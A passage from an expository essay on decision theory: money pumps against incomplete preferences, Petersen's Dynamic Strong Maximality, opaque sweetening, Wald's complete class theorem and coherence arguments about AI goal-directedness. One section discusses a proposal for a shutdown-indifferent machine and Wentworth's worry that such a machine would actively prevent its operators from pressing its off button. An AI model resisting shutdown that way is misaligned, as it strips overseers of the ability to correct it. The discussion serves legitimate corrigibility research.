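An agent can avoid the loss in the first case by exchanging what it has only for something strictly better. The AI researcher John Wentworth described such an agent in the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* as a committee whose members must all approve any change. The committee keeps A in the souring case because its members don't all favor B. But it also keeps A in the sweetening case for the same reason, so it never gets the extra dollar and, by its own preferences, has followed a dominated policy.

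Thornley proposes a different rule, under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything worse than that option. In the souring case, the agent may keep A, or it may take B and then refuse A−, which is worse than the A it gave up. In the sweetening case, it may make both exchanges, since A+ is not worse than A.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the whole tree, and it reasons backward from later choices. Suppose the agent has given up A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule would make it act against its preferences only if it excluded B for being worse than A while the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But an agent that reasons backward would have seen that giving up A could only lead to something worse, and would have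 kept A.

Thornley concludes that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness without giving anything up. These pumps assume that the agent won't follow a rule like this one, so they don't apply to all agents. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley doubts that they give such an agent any reason to satisfy those axioms.

The rule alone doesn't secure every available gain. It applies only to options the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't stop the agent from keeping A in the sweetening case.

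### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson accepts that the single-souring pump fails to exploit agents with incomplete preferences, but constructs another that supposedly makes them pay. It relies on a principle of precaution. Suppose the agent can take X now, or go on to a later choice between Y and X−, a slightly worse version of X. If the agent doesn't prefer Y to X−, the principle requires it to take X, because going on can't get it anything it prefers to X and might leave it with X−.

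In the single-souring pump, this principle protects the agent by making it keep A. In a longer series of offers, it does the opposite. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, and B− slightly worse than B, with gaps between every version of the egg and every version of the album. The agent holds A and gets up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses, it may end up with | What it must do |
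|---|---|---|---|
| 1: exchange A for A− | A− | A−− or B | accept |
| 2: exchange A for A−− | A−− | B | either |
| 3: exchange A for B | B | A or B− | accept |
| 4: exchange A for B− | B− | A | either |

At offer 4, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B−, so it might choose either. At offer 3, it can have B for certain or go on to offer 4, and precaution requires it to take B. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A−− and B, and the agent might again choose either. At offer 1, it can have A− for certain or risk ending up with A−−, with no prospect of anything it prefers to A−. So it takes A−, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson adds that repeating the scheme can make the agent pay a large sum just to send the exploiter away.

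The precaution principle has to carry this argument, and Gustafsson derives it from the single-souring case:

1. Making both exchanges is irrational, since the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational. By then A is out of reach, and the agent has a gap between B and A−.
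4. So the first exchange is irrational if the agent goes on to make the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does later. So the first exchange is irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

The conclusion is surprising because an agent that swaps the egg for the album and keeps the album has supposedly made a mistake, even though it doesn't prefer the egg. This is even more surprising if the agent was certain it would keep the album, perhaps because it always breaks ties the same way. Gustafsson replies that this certainty makes no difference, because no step in the argument depends on what the agent expects to do. To block the argument, someone would have to claim that the agent's way of breaking ties makes it irrational to take A− at the second choice. That claim contradicts Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that only the options still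 available matter.

Rabinowicz has challenged the second step. An agent might be undecided between two complete rankings, which from best to worst are B, A, A− and A, A−, B. The first ranking supports exchanging A for B, and the second supports exchanging B for A−. But both rank A above A−, so making both exchanges is irrational even though each has a ranking in its favor. Gustafsson answers that a ban on making both exchanges is useless if it never excludes a particular choice, because an agent can only act at one moment at a time.

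Thornley's rule does exclude taking A− after giving up A. It also defeats the forcing pump. An agent that has refused B at offer 3 won't take B− at offer 4, so it risks nothing by refusing B. An agent that has refused A− at offer 1 won't take A−− at offer 2. An agent that follows the rule therefore ends up with A or B and never pays.

Gustafsson regards this as letting a sunk cost affect the decision, since an option that is gone should no longer matter. The same complaint arose about the resolute chooser in the independence pump, but it has less force here. The resolute chooser had to keep a gamble when it preferred a sure $1 million. An agent with a gap has no preference to override and needs some way to pick. Picking based on what it has already turned down is no less reasonable than tossing a coin, and it prevents a loss. The forcing pump therefore works against agents that have gaps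 and ignore their past choices, but Gustafsson's premises give other agents with gaps little reason to change.

### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a rule that also deals with missed gains, and distinguishes two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit this. Wentworth's committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic, as the sweetening case shows.

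Petersen doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, only that they are "Suzumura consistent", which means that no cycle of "at least as good as" rankings contains a strict preference. Such preferences can always be extended to a complete and transitive ranking.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), builds on strong maximality, an earlier rule by the philosopher Richard Bradley. Under Bradley's rule, the agent first eliminates every option that is worse than some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly equal to one it has already eliminated. DSM applies this test to whole policies. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that was not strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another policy that passes. This extra condition only breaks ties, so it never requires a choice against the agent's preferences.

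In the two egg cases, the three rules allow these results:

| Rule | Second offer is A− | Second offer is A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: exchange only for something strictly better | A | A |
| Thornley: never choose anything worse than what was turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Petersen: DSM | A or B | B or A+ |

DSM excludes A from the last column because the agent compares whole policies at the start and strictly prefers accepting both offers to keeping A. The agent may still end up with the album, since it does not prefer A+ to the album.

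Petersen proves six propositions for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences. They cover the myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers described earlier.

| Proposition | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks one step ahead, uses strong maximality, faces no chance events | Unexploitable |
| 2 | Naive, uses DSM, faces no chance events | Opportunistic |
| 3 | Naive, uses DSM, faces chance events whose probabilities don't depend on what it plans to do afterward | Dynamically consistent |
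| 4 | Sophisticated, uses strong maximality without the condition about the past | Not always opportunistic |
| 5 | Sophisticated, uses DSM, faces no chance events | Reaches an outcome that passes strong maximality |
| 6 | Sophisticated, uses DSM, faces chance events of any kind | Dynamically consistent |

The first result holds because strict preferences that compelled an agent to trade its way to something worse than it started with would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency excludes. In the other propositions, dynamic consistency means that the agent's judgments agree over time. A policy it accepts at the start remains acceptable as it proceeds, and any way of continuing that it accepts later is one it would have accepted at the start. This is why it never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

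Proposition 4 concerns an agent that handles ties by "splitting". When it reasons backward and reaches a choice that its preferences leave open, it solves the rest of the tree separately for each way of resolving that choice, then takes the solution it likes best. Petersen attributes the failure to the fact that backward reasoning compares options at one point in the tree, while options that are equally acceptable in a small set may not be equally acceptable in a larger one. For example, A− and B are both acceptable when they are the only options, but if A is also available, B is still acceptable and A− is not. An agent that compares only A− and B can't take account of that difference. The condition about the past in DSM restores the missing comparison, which is how Propositions 5 and 6 succeed where Proposition 4 fails.

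A resolute agent does not need this repair because it keeps to the policy it accepted at the start, and Petersen treats its case as settled by definition. Together, the propositions are strong evidence against the claim that preferential gaps lead to dominated policies, at least when the agent knows the decision tree.

### Whether the agent completes its preferences anyway

An agent can avoid losses like this only by restricting its later choices. Once it has given up A for B, it will always refuse A−, as if it preferred B to A−. After enough such choices, it might behave like an agent with complete preferences, because the gaps in its preferences would no longer affect what it does. Petersen calls this the Trammelling Concern.

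In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that no such change occurs in a tree that the agent knows. They borrow Bradley's distinction between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent makes. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and the two lie in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't mean the mule prefers hay, because it could have set off toward the water. In the same way, an agent using DSM picks arbitrarily among acceptable policies at the start, and its later choices only carry out that policy. If a new choice comes up later, Petersen and Chen treat it as a continuation of the same tree, for which the agent's policy already specifies what to do. Petersen gives separate results for agents that come across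 options they never considered.

In a comment under Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a policy at the start, and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the policy. Nobody knew beforehand which preferences those would be, but Wentworth does not think this changes the problem.

The disagreement matters because Thornley has proposed giving a machine preference gaps between outcomes that differ in when it shuts down, so that it won't try to influence whether anyone presses its off button. Wentworth worries that the machine would choose at the start between a policy in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does, and would then actively prevent its operators from changing the result.

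Petersen explained in reply that the options open at the start matter because the agent must have a gap between the permitted options if one of them can be improved without changing which options are permitted. This is the sweetening test applied to policies. Petersen added that the proposal depends heavily on a further principle for choices under uncertainty. Roughly, this principle requires the machine to have no preference about shifting probability between courses of events with different shutdown times. In general, the machine can satisfy it only if it has gaps between those courses of events.

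Both sides can agree that, in a single run, an agent that takes the album and keeps it behaves just like one that always ranked the album higher. The difference appears when someone changes the options or restarts the agent. With a dollar added to the egg, an agent that was indifferent will take the egg, while an agent with a preference gap between the two may still take either. So a utility function may fit everything the agent does in one run while no single function fits everything it is disposed to do. Thornley's opponents need a fit to all the agent's dispositions if they want to predict its behavior in new situations. Wentworth's point still holds for a machine's behavior after it has settled on a policy. Petersen's answer to Wentworth depends on the additional principle about shutdown times, since DSM alone doesn't prevent the machine from protecting the policy it has picked.

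### Better chances, but no better result in either state

Chance creates a different difficulty for agents with gaps, which the philosopher Caspar Hare introduced as the puzzle of opaque sweetening. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album. Somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. The agent must choose a box without knowing how the coin fell:

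| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | egg and $1 | album and $1 |
| Right box | album | egg |

The left box offers the same chances of an egg and of an album as the right box, plus a dollar either way. By stochastic dominance, the agent should therefore prefer the left box. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of something at least as good as that outcome, and a higher probability for at least one outcome. Both boxes give a one-half chance of something at least as good as the egg, but only the left box gives any chance of something at least as good as the egg and a dollar.

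Yet the left box isn't better in either state. If the coin fell heads, the choice is between the egg with a dollar and the album, and the agent has a gap between those. If it fell tails, the choice is between the album with a dollar and the egg, and the agent has a gap there too. The agent will receive a single prize rather than a set of chances, and it knows that it would have no preference between the boxes if it learned how the coin fell, so it is unclear why it should have one now.

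Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject this reasoning and argue that the agent must prefer the left box. Bader (2017) had argued for the same conclusion in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*. Francis and Gustafsson rely on transitivity and on the sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice between two gambles should not depend on states in which both have the same result. They also assume that reasoning about chances is appropriate at least where the agent can compare all the prizes.

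A further example shows how much these premises imply. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and let Z be a prize worse than both the egg (A) and the album (B):

| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Z |
| 2 | Z | B | A |
| 3 | B | Z | A |
| 4 | B | A | Z |

Each step down the table swaps Z with one of the other two prizes. The agent can compare Z with either of them, and the swap doesn't change the probability of any prize, so the agent should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same result if the ball is blue, so by the sure-thing principle the agent must also be indifferent between "egg on red, album on green" and the reverse. That is the choice between the two boxes without the added dollar. Since the dollar improves the left box whichever way the coin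 fell, the agent must prefer the left box once the dollar is added.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can accept all this and take the left box. If it takes the right box instead, it breaks one of the premises, but it doesn't follow a dominated policy in the sense used so far, because the left box isn't better in either state. The argument therefore requires more of an agent than avoiding sure loss.

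Other arguments of this type are against incompleteness itself. Lederman describes a consumer who would like one more apple and one more orange, but has a gap between their present holdings and each of two trades. One trade adds four apples and takes away two oranges, and the other adds four oranges and takes away two apples. A coin toss between the trades adds one apple and one orange on average, so we might expect the consumer to prefer the toss to their present holdings, but they don't prefer either of its possible results to those holdings. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle doesn't apply to the boxes, because the egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone, even though the two come up in different states.

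Lederman proves that, given some other plausible axioms, an agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence. Lederman gives up independence, and shows that a theory with incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance is consistent.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use the same principle, Negative Dominance, to argue that all outcomes are comparable in how good they are. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better than the other, and that slightly improving the artist's life doesn't change this. One lottery flips a coin to decide which of two people becomes an artist and which a banker. A second lottery makes both of them artists with slightly improved lives on heads, and both bankers on tails. Each person has better chances in the second lottery, which suggests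 that it is better overall. But neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that it is not better. This conflict can't arise if all outcomes are comparable. Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability would most naturally respond by rejecting Negative Dominance, so the argument is far from decisive. It shows that anyone with gaps in their ranking of outcomes must give up a principle that looks attractive, not that they suffer a loss.

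The pattern of the two boxes can also arise from an agent's own choices, and this puts pressure on Thornley's rule. Suppose that the agent will choose between A and B− if a fair coin falls heads, and between A− and B if it falls tails. To see which policies fit a complete ranking, value the egg at 10 and the album at *v*, with each dollar worth 1:

| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Values of *v* that fit |
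|---|---|---|
| A | A− | 9 or less |
| A | B | from 9 to 11 |
| B− | B | 11 or more |
| B− | A− | none |

Thornley's rule allows the last policy, because in neither state has the agent turned down anything better than what it takes. No other policy is better state by state either. But choosing A on heads and B on tails gives the same even chance of the egg or the album and costs a dollar less. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore exclude the last policy. A common way to extend incomplete preferences to gambles is to rank one policy above another whenever every utility function the agent takes seriously gives it a higher expected value, and an agent that does this must also exclude the last policy. The agent may then choose any of the other three policies. Each maximizes expected utility for some value of *v*, though the agent's preferences don't determine that value.

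## Why undominated policies maximize expected utility for some prior

The agent with the egg and the album had three policies that were not stochastically dominated, and each maximizes expected utility for some value of the album. The complete class theorem is similar, except that the unknown quantities are the probabilities of the states. Under certain conditions, if no available policy dominates the one an agent follows, then that policy maximizes expected utility for some prior. Of the theorems in the coherence debate, this one comes closest to what Thornley's first premise requires, because it is about dominated policies. It is also the one Yudkowsky relied on.

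### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald wanted a general way to compare rules for making decisions from data. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of an inspector who has to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after checking only a sample, because inspecting every unit would cost too much. A policy specifies what the inspector does for each possible sample.

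For a small version with made-up numbers, suppose that 10% of the units in a good batch are defective and 50% of those in a bad one. The inspector checks one unit. Accepting a good batch or rejecting a bad one is worth 10, and a mistake is worth 0. A policy's utility in each state is now an average over the units that the inspector might happen to draw:

| Policy | Utility if the batch is good | Utility if it is bad | Best when the probability of a good batch is |
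|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 10 | 0 | 5/6 or more |
| Always reject | 0 | 10 | 5/14 or less |
| Accept if the unit works | 9 | 5 | from 5/14 to 5/6 |
| Accept if the unit is defective | 1 | 5 | never |

Accepting the batch if the unit works dominates accepting it if the unit is defective, which uses the evidence backward. An inspector who started with a probability of 0.6 that the batch is good, and updated it in the standard way, would also follow the dominating policy. A working unit raises that probability to about 0.73, so the inspector accepts, and a defective one lowers it to about 0.23, so the inspector rejects. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) explains that, under some mild conditions, choosing the best whole policy for a prior is generally equivalent to updating and then choosing the best action. A theorem that connects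 undominated policies to priors therefore connects them to updating as well.

Wald published his main result a few years before the book, in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). It concerns the class of all policies that are best for some prior. Under fairly weak conditions, for any policy outside this class, some policy inside it does at least as well in every state, so someone who considers only this class misses nothing better. Statisticians call such a class "essentially complete". They call a class "complete" if every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it.

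When there are finitely many states, and the agent may choose between policies at random, the theorem has two parts:

- If a policy is best for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, it is admissible.
- If a policy is admissible, it is best for at least one prior.

The first part is easy to prove. A dominating policy would do at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Since that state has positive probability, the dominating policy would have higher expected utility. The proof of the second part uses some geometry.

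### The slope of a line as a prior

Each of the original four policies is a point on a graph, with its utility in s1 along the bottom and its utility in s2 up the side:

```
Utility in s2
 10 B
    |  .
    |     .
    |        .
  6 |           C
    |            .
    |              .
  3 |         D     .
    |                .
    |                  .
  0 +-------------------A
    0         5 6       10
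              Utility in s1
```

An agent that picks A with some probability and C otherwise gets average utilities on the straight line between A and C. By mixing all four policies in different proportions, an agent can reach any point in the four-sided shape with corners A, C, B and D.

Another policy would dominate an admissible policy such as C if its point lay above C, to the right of C, or both. No part of the shape lies in that region, so we can draw a straight line through C with the shape on one side and the region on the other.

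The slope of this line gives a prior. If *p* is the probability of s1, then points with the same expected utility lie on a line with slope −*p*/(1 − *p*). The edge from B to C has slope −2/3, which corresponds to *p* = 0.4, and the edge from C to A has slope −3/2, which corresponds to *p* = 0.6. A line through C avoids cutting into the shape only if its slope is between these two, so C is best when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. A steeper line touches the shape at A, which is best when *p* is at least 0.6, and a flatter one touches it at B, which is best when *p* is at most 0.4. Any downward-sloping line through D has part of the shape above it, so D is never best.

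With more states, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let *x* be the list of an admissible policy's utilities, one for each state. Let S be the set of all lists that the agent can reach, including by randomizing, and let Q be the set of all lists that would dominate *x*. S and Q have no member in common, and each contains every mixture of its own members.
2. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are weights for the states, not all zero, and a number *c*, such that the weighted sum is at most *c* for every list in S and at least *c* for every list in Q.
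3. None of the weights is negative. Q contains lists with arbitrarily high utilities in any one state, and a negative weight on that state would push the sum below *c*.
4. Dividing the weights and *c* by the total of the weights makes the weights add up to 1, so they form a prior.
5. Some lists in Q are as close to *x* as we like, so the weighted sum for *x* is at least *c*. But *x* is also in S, so the sum is at most *c*. It is therefore exactly *c*, and nothing the agent can reach has a higher expected utility.

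De Finetti's theorem has a similar proof, which uses the direction of the separating line to set an opponent's stakes. The proof here has no opponent and uses the direction to find beliefs under which the agent's choice maximizes expected utility.

### A policy that only a coin toss dominates

Now suppose that C yields 4 in both states instead of 6. None of the other three policies dominates it, because A and D yield less than 4 in s2 and B yields less than 4 in s1. But no prior makes C best, because under every prior C has an expected utility of 4 and either A or B has at least 5. If the agent couldn't randomize, C would be a counterexample to the theorem. But the fair coin toss between A and B that dominated D earlier also dominates C, because it averages 5 in either state.

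*Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) gives one way to find the right coin, taken from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. For a given *p*, A's expected utility exceeds C's by 10*p* − 4, and B's exceeds C's by 6 − 10*p*. These two leads always add up to 2, so an equal mixture of A and B is ahead of C by 1 whatever *p* is. If C yields 6, as it did originally, the leads add up to −2, and neither is positive when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if a policy is not best for any prior, we can plot its rivals' leads for every prior and separate them from the region where no rival is ahead. This time the direction of the separating line gives the weights of the mixture.

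However, 5 is only the coin toss's average. The toss yields either 10 or 0, while C always yields 4. If we count the result of the toss as part of the state, there are four states instead of two. The toss yields 10 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so it no longer dominates C. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent already values gambles with known chances by their average utility, as an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms does. What the agent can guarantee also depends on whether we average over the toss. The coin toss guarantees 5 if we take the lower of its averages in s1 and s2, but 0 if we take its worst possible outcome.

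### Priors that rule out a state

The proof shows that none of the weights is negative, but some of them could be zero. A prior with zeros doesn't protect an agent from dominated policies, which is why an agent certain of s1 could choose the earlier policy E, with utilities (10, −5). (If a policy is the only best one for a prior, it is admissible even when the prior contains zeros.)

The AI researcher Abram Demski originally stated the theorem in a stronger form in *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), claiming that every admissible policy is best for some prior without zeros. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor replied with a counterexample in which an agent must forecast the probability that a single coin flip lands heads. If the forecast is *q*, the agent loses (1 − *q*)² on heads and *q*² on tails. (Taylor's comment swaps the two losses, which doesn't affect the point.) Forecasting 0 is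 the only policy that loses nothing on tails, so no other policy dominates it. But if the agent's prior probability of heads is *p*, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Forecasting 0 is therefore best only for a prior that gives heads zero probability.

On a graph, the possible forecasts form a smooth curve. Its slope at the forecast *q* is −*q*/(1 − *q*), so it is horizontal at 0. The only line that separates the curve from the dominating region there is also horizontal, which gives heads no weight. If the curve had a corner at 0, the line could tilt and give heads some weight. For example, if the agent may only forecast in steps of 0.1, then 0 is best whenever the prior probability of heads is 0.05 or less.

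Demski conceded the point, but suspected that the stronger version might still hold with finitely many actions. Cheng and Börgers prove that it does. With finitely many states and finitely many policies (not counting mixtures), every admissible policy is best for some prior that gives every state positive probability. They add that statisticians don't seem to have noticed this, although the economist David Pearce proved the equivalent result for strategies in games in 1984. Thornley summarizes the theorem in the stronger form, which is right for finite problems but not in general.

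Taylor's example also shows that admissibility does little to limit an agent's worst-case loss. The agent that forecast 0 loses 1, the largest possible loss, if the coin lands heads. Had it forecast 0.5, it would have lost only 0.25 whichever way the coin landed.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, an admissible policy may not be best for any ordinary prior, even one that gives some states probability zero. Suppose someone wants to estimate a quantity that could be any real number, using one measurement with a normally distributed error of variance 1. The loss is the square of the difference between the estimate and the true value. Reporting the measurement is admissible. But if the prior is a normal distribution centered on 0 with variance *K*, the best estimate is the measurement multiplied by *K*/(*K* + 1), which is closer to 0. As *K* grows, this estimate approaches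 the measurement but never reaches it. No other ordinary prior makes the measurement the best estimate either.

Statisticians responded by including the limits of policies that are best for some prior. Under some conditions every admissible policy is such a limit, but a limit need not be admissible. For example, someone who measures three or more unrelated quantities and reports the measurements is following such a limit, but Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that another policy has a lower expected total loss whatever the true quantities are.

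Duanmu and Roy survey the conditions used since Wald to recover some version of the theorem, then avoid them by allowing a new kind of number. Their result uses a weaker property than admissibility. A policy is "extended admissible" if no other policy beats it in every state by at least some fixed positive amount. The earlier policy E has this property because A ties with it in s1 rather than beating it. When there are finitely many states, a policy is extended admissible exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some prior, which may give some states zero probability.

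To extend this to any number of states, Duanmu and Roy allow priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They use nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic in which such numbers obey the usual rules of arithmetic. A policy whose expected loss is finite in every state is extended admissible exactly when, for one of these priors, its expected loss is at most infinitesimally more than any other policy's. They also show that ordinary priors are enough if the set of states is compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints) and each policy's expected loss changes continuously from state to state. The equivalence can fail without either condition.

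In a sequel, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) prove that if the agent may randomize, every admissible policy is best, among the ordinary policies, for a prior that gives every state a positive but perhaps infinitesimal probability. This covers Taylor's forecaster. If the probability of heads is infinitesimal, forecasting 0 has an infinitesimal expected loss, while any ordinary forecast above 0 has a larger one. An infinitesimal forecast would do better still, but the forecaster can't choose one. Such a prior adds little to a description of the agent, because a forecaster who has it behaves as though it were certain of tails and considered heads only to break ties.

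None of these results guarantees that an admissible policy exists. For example, no policy is admissible in Gustafsson's endless series of trades, where stopping one trade later always gives a better outcome.

### Demski's case for the theorem

Demski considers the complete class theorem a better reason to maximize expected utility than Dutch books or money pumps, because it applies directly to the decision the agent faces rather than to hypothetical bets and trades. For example, an inspector who accepts batches only when the sampled unit is defective does worse than necessary on real batches, even if nobody ever offers the inspector a bet.

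A critic who uses a money pump demonstrates the agent's mistake by exploiting it. Demski points out that when a policy is dominated, the critic can demonstrate the mistake by helping the agent instead, because another available policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Demski thinks this answers the concerns of the economist Charles Manski, whose paper *Actualist Rationality* dismisses the complete class theorem along with the other arguments.

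This is an advantage, but the theorem still assumes some probabilities, an assumption Demski tries to remove. In the inspection example, the chance of drawing a defective unit from each kind of batch is given at the start. We could instead treat each of the four combinations of batch and unit, such as "good batch, defective unit", as a separate state, so that the state determines what the inspector sees. Dominance then rules out fewer policies. Even accepting the batch only when the unit is defective is admissible, since that policy gives the right decision in two states where the sensible policy makes a mistake.

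Demski similarly plans to handle randomized policies by making the results of coin tosses part of the state. Demski expects the independence axiom to then follow from admissibility, and uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato to do without continuity, though some utilities may then be infinite. This is only a sketch. A finished argument would have to explain cases like the version of C that yields 4, which the coin toss doesn't dominate when the toss's results are part of the state.

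### Preferences within each state

To plot a policy as a point, we need a number for how good its result is in each state. Thornley objects that this presupposes complete and transitive preferences within each state, so the theorem can't be a reason to have them. Demski gets the numbers by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem within each state, but the objection still applies because that theorem also assumes completeness and transitivity. Demski hopes to weaken its independence and continuity assumptions, which would leave these two in place.

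The theorem can fail when preferences are incomplete, as they are for the agent with the egg and the album. If that agent takes the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg minus a dollar on tails, no other policy is better in either state. But no single value of the album fits both choices, so this policy isn't best under any prior that gives both heads and tails a positive probability.

A defender of coherence arguments could use money pumps to establish completeness and transitivity, and then apply the complete class theorem. This would give the kind of result that Thornley denies exists. But the argument would be no stronger than the money pump against preferential gaps, which an agent can escape by considering the options it has already turned down. On its own, the theorem shows only that if an agent's preferences within each state are complete and transitive, it values gambles with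 known chances by their average utility, and it never follows a dominated policy, then it acts as though it maximized expected utility for some prior.

### Fitting a prior to a choice

An agent can act as though it had a prior without having used one. Taylor made this point in another comment, about a version of the theorem for groups. If we replace the states with people, the same proof shows that whenever nobody can gain from a change unless somebody else loses, the outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the people's utilities. One such outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of each person's gain over having no agreement. It also maximizes a weighted sum, but we learn the weights only after finding the solution by other means. In Taylor's terms, the weighted sum can rationalize the outcome but did not generate it, and the same criticism applies to priors. Demski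 largely agreed.

An agent can even have a prior and ignore it. Suppose an agent is 90% confident of s1 but picks B from the original table. By its own prior, B has an expected utility of 1 and A has 9. B is still admissible, and it maximizes expected utility for any prior that gives s1 a probability of 0.4 or less. The theorem guarantees that such a prior exists, but it need not be the agent's own.

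Other agents decide without any prior. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017), a decision maker who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if maximizing it. This is true even of someone who picks the policy with the best guarantee. In the original table that policy is C, which is also optimal for an agent that thinks the two states equally likely, one of the priors least favorable to the agent. The economist Klaus Nehring (2016) makes the related point that the proper function of representation theorems is to redescribe a class of behavior compactly, not to explain it.

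Whether an agent that dislikes unknown odds looks like an expected utility maximizer can depend on when it has to commit to a decision. In 1992, the economists James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed that an investor who dislikes unknown odds might refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected utility maximizer would do. Their investor knows the price when deciding. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020), the investor instead places limit orders, which are instructions given in advance to buy or sell if the price reaches a certain level. Everything the investor does is then consistent with maximizing expected utility. This fits the complete class theorem, which is about whole policies an agent adopts before it observes anything.

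A prior that merely fits one decision is not much help in predicting an agent's behavior. Cheng and Börgers note that if every undominated option is best for some belief, then "the agent won't choose a dominated option" is the sharpest prediction that holds whatever the agent believes. Adding that the agent maximizes expected utility for some prior doesn't narrow the prediction further.

The theorem's condition is harder to meet when one policy covers several decisions. Suppose an agent always tosses a fair coin between two options. In its first decision the options yield (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the toss is optimal only for a prior of 1/2 on s1. In the second they yield (20, 0) and (0, 10), and the toss is optimal only for a prior of 1/3 on s1. Each toss is undominated on its own, but no single prior fits both. If the same unknown state governs both decisions and the utilities add up, the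 two tosses together average 15 in s1 and 10 in s2. Taking (0, 10) in the first decision and (20, 0) in the second yields 20 in s1 and 10 in s2, so the agent's overall policy is dominated.

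## When the theorems rule out no policy

The agent that tossed a coin in both decisions followed a dominated policy, but only because the two decisions shared the same two states and had definite payoffs. Results like this can fail when the states or outcomes are described in more detail. With enough detail, any policy is optimal for some utility function, and any policy is also optimal for some prior. We then can't infer anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it is coherent.

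### Outcomes that include everything the agent does

Suppose an outcome is an entire history of the world, including every action the agent takes. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to each history in which the agent always follows the policy, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy then yields 1 in every state, which is the highest possible utility, so the policy maximizes expected utility for every prior and has the best possible guarantee. For example, a robot whose policy is to lie on the floor and twitch is certain to get a utility of 1 under the function defined for that policy.

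In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this observation in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to argue against people who inferred from coherence arguments that advanced AI would pursue goals and therefore be dangerous. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, his argument is that any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not imply being goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between maximizing utility and being goal-directed.

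Shah did not formally define "goal-directed." Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts takes it to mean roughly that an agent acts in similar ways across situations and gathers resources. In her reconstruction of the dispute in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), changing the definition would not make the original argument work. Some behavior is harmless, so a concept of goal-directedness broad enough to cover all behavior can't imply danger.

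The same freedom lets us explain away money pumps. Bales describes an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent's preferences may not be cyclic, because it may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and thought each trade worth a penny. Grace compares such an agent to a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The traveler is back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

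Gustafsson's rule for describing outcomes treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule would exclude some redescriptions, but it is less clear that it excludes this one, because wanting different fruit at different times is not obviously irrational.

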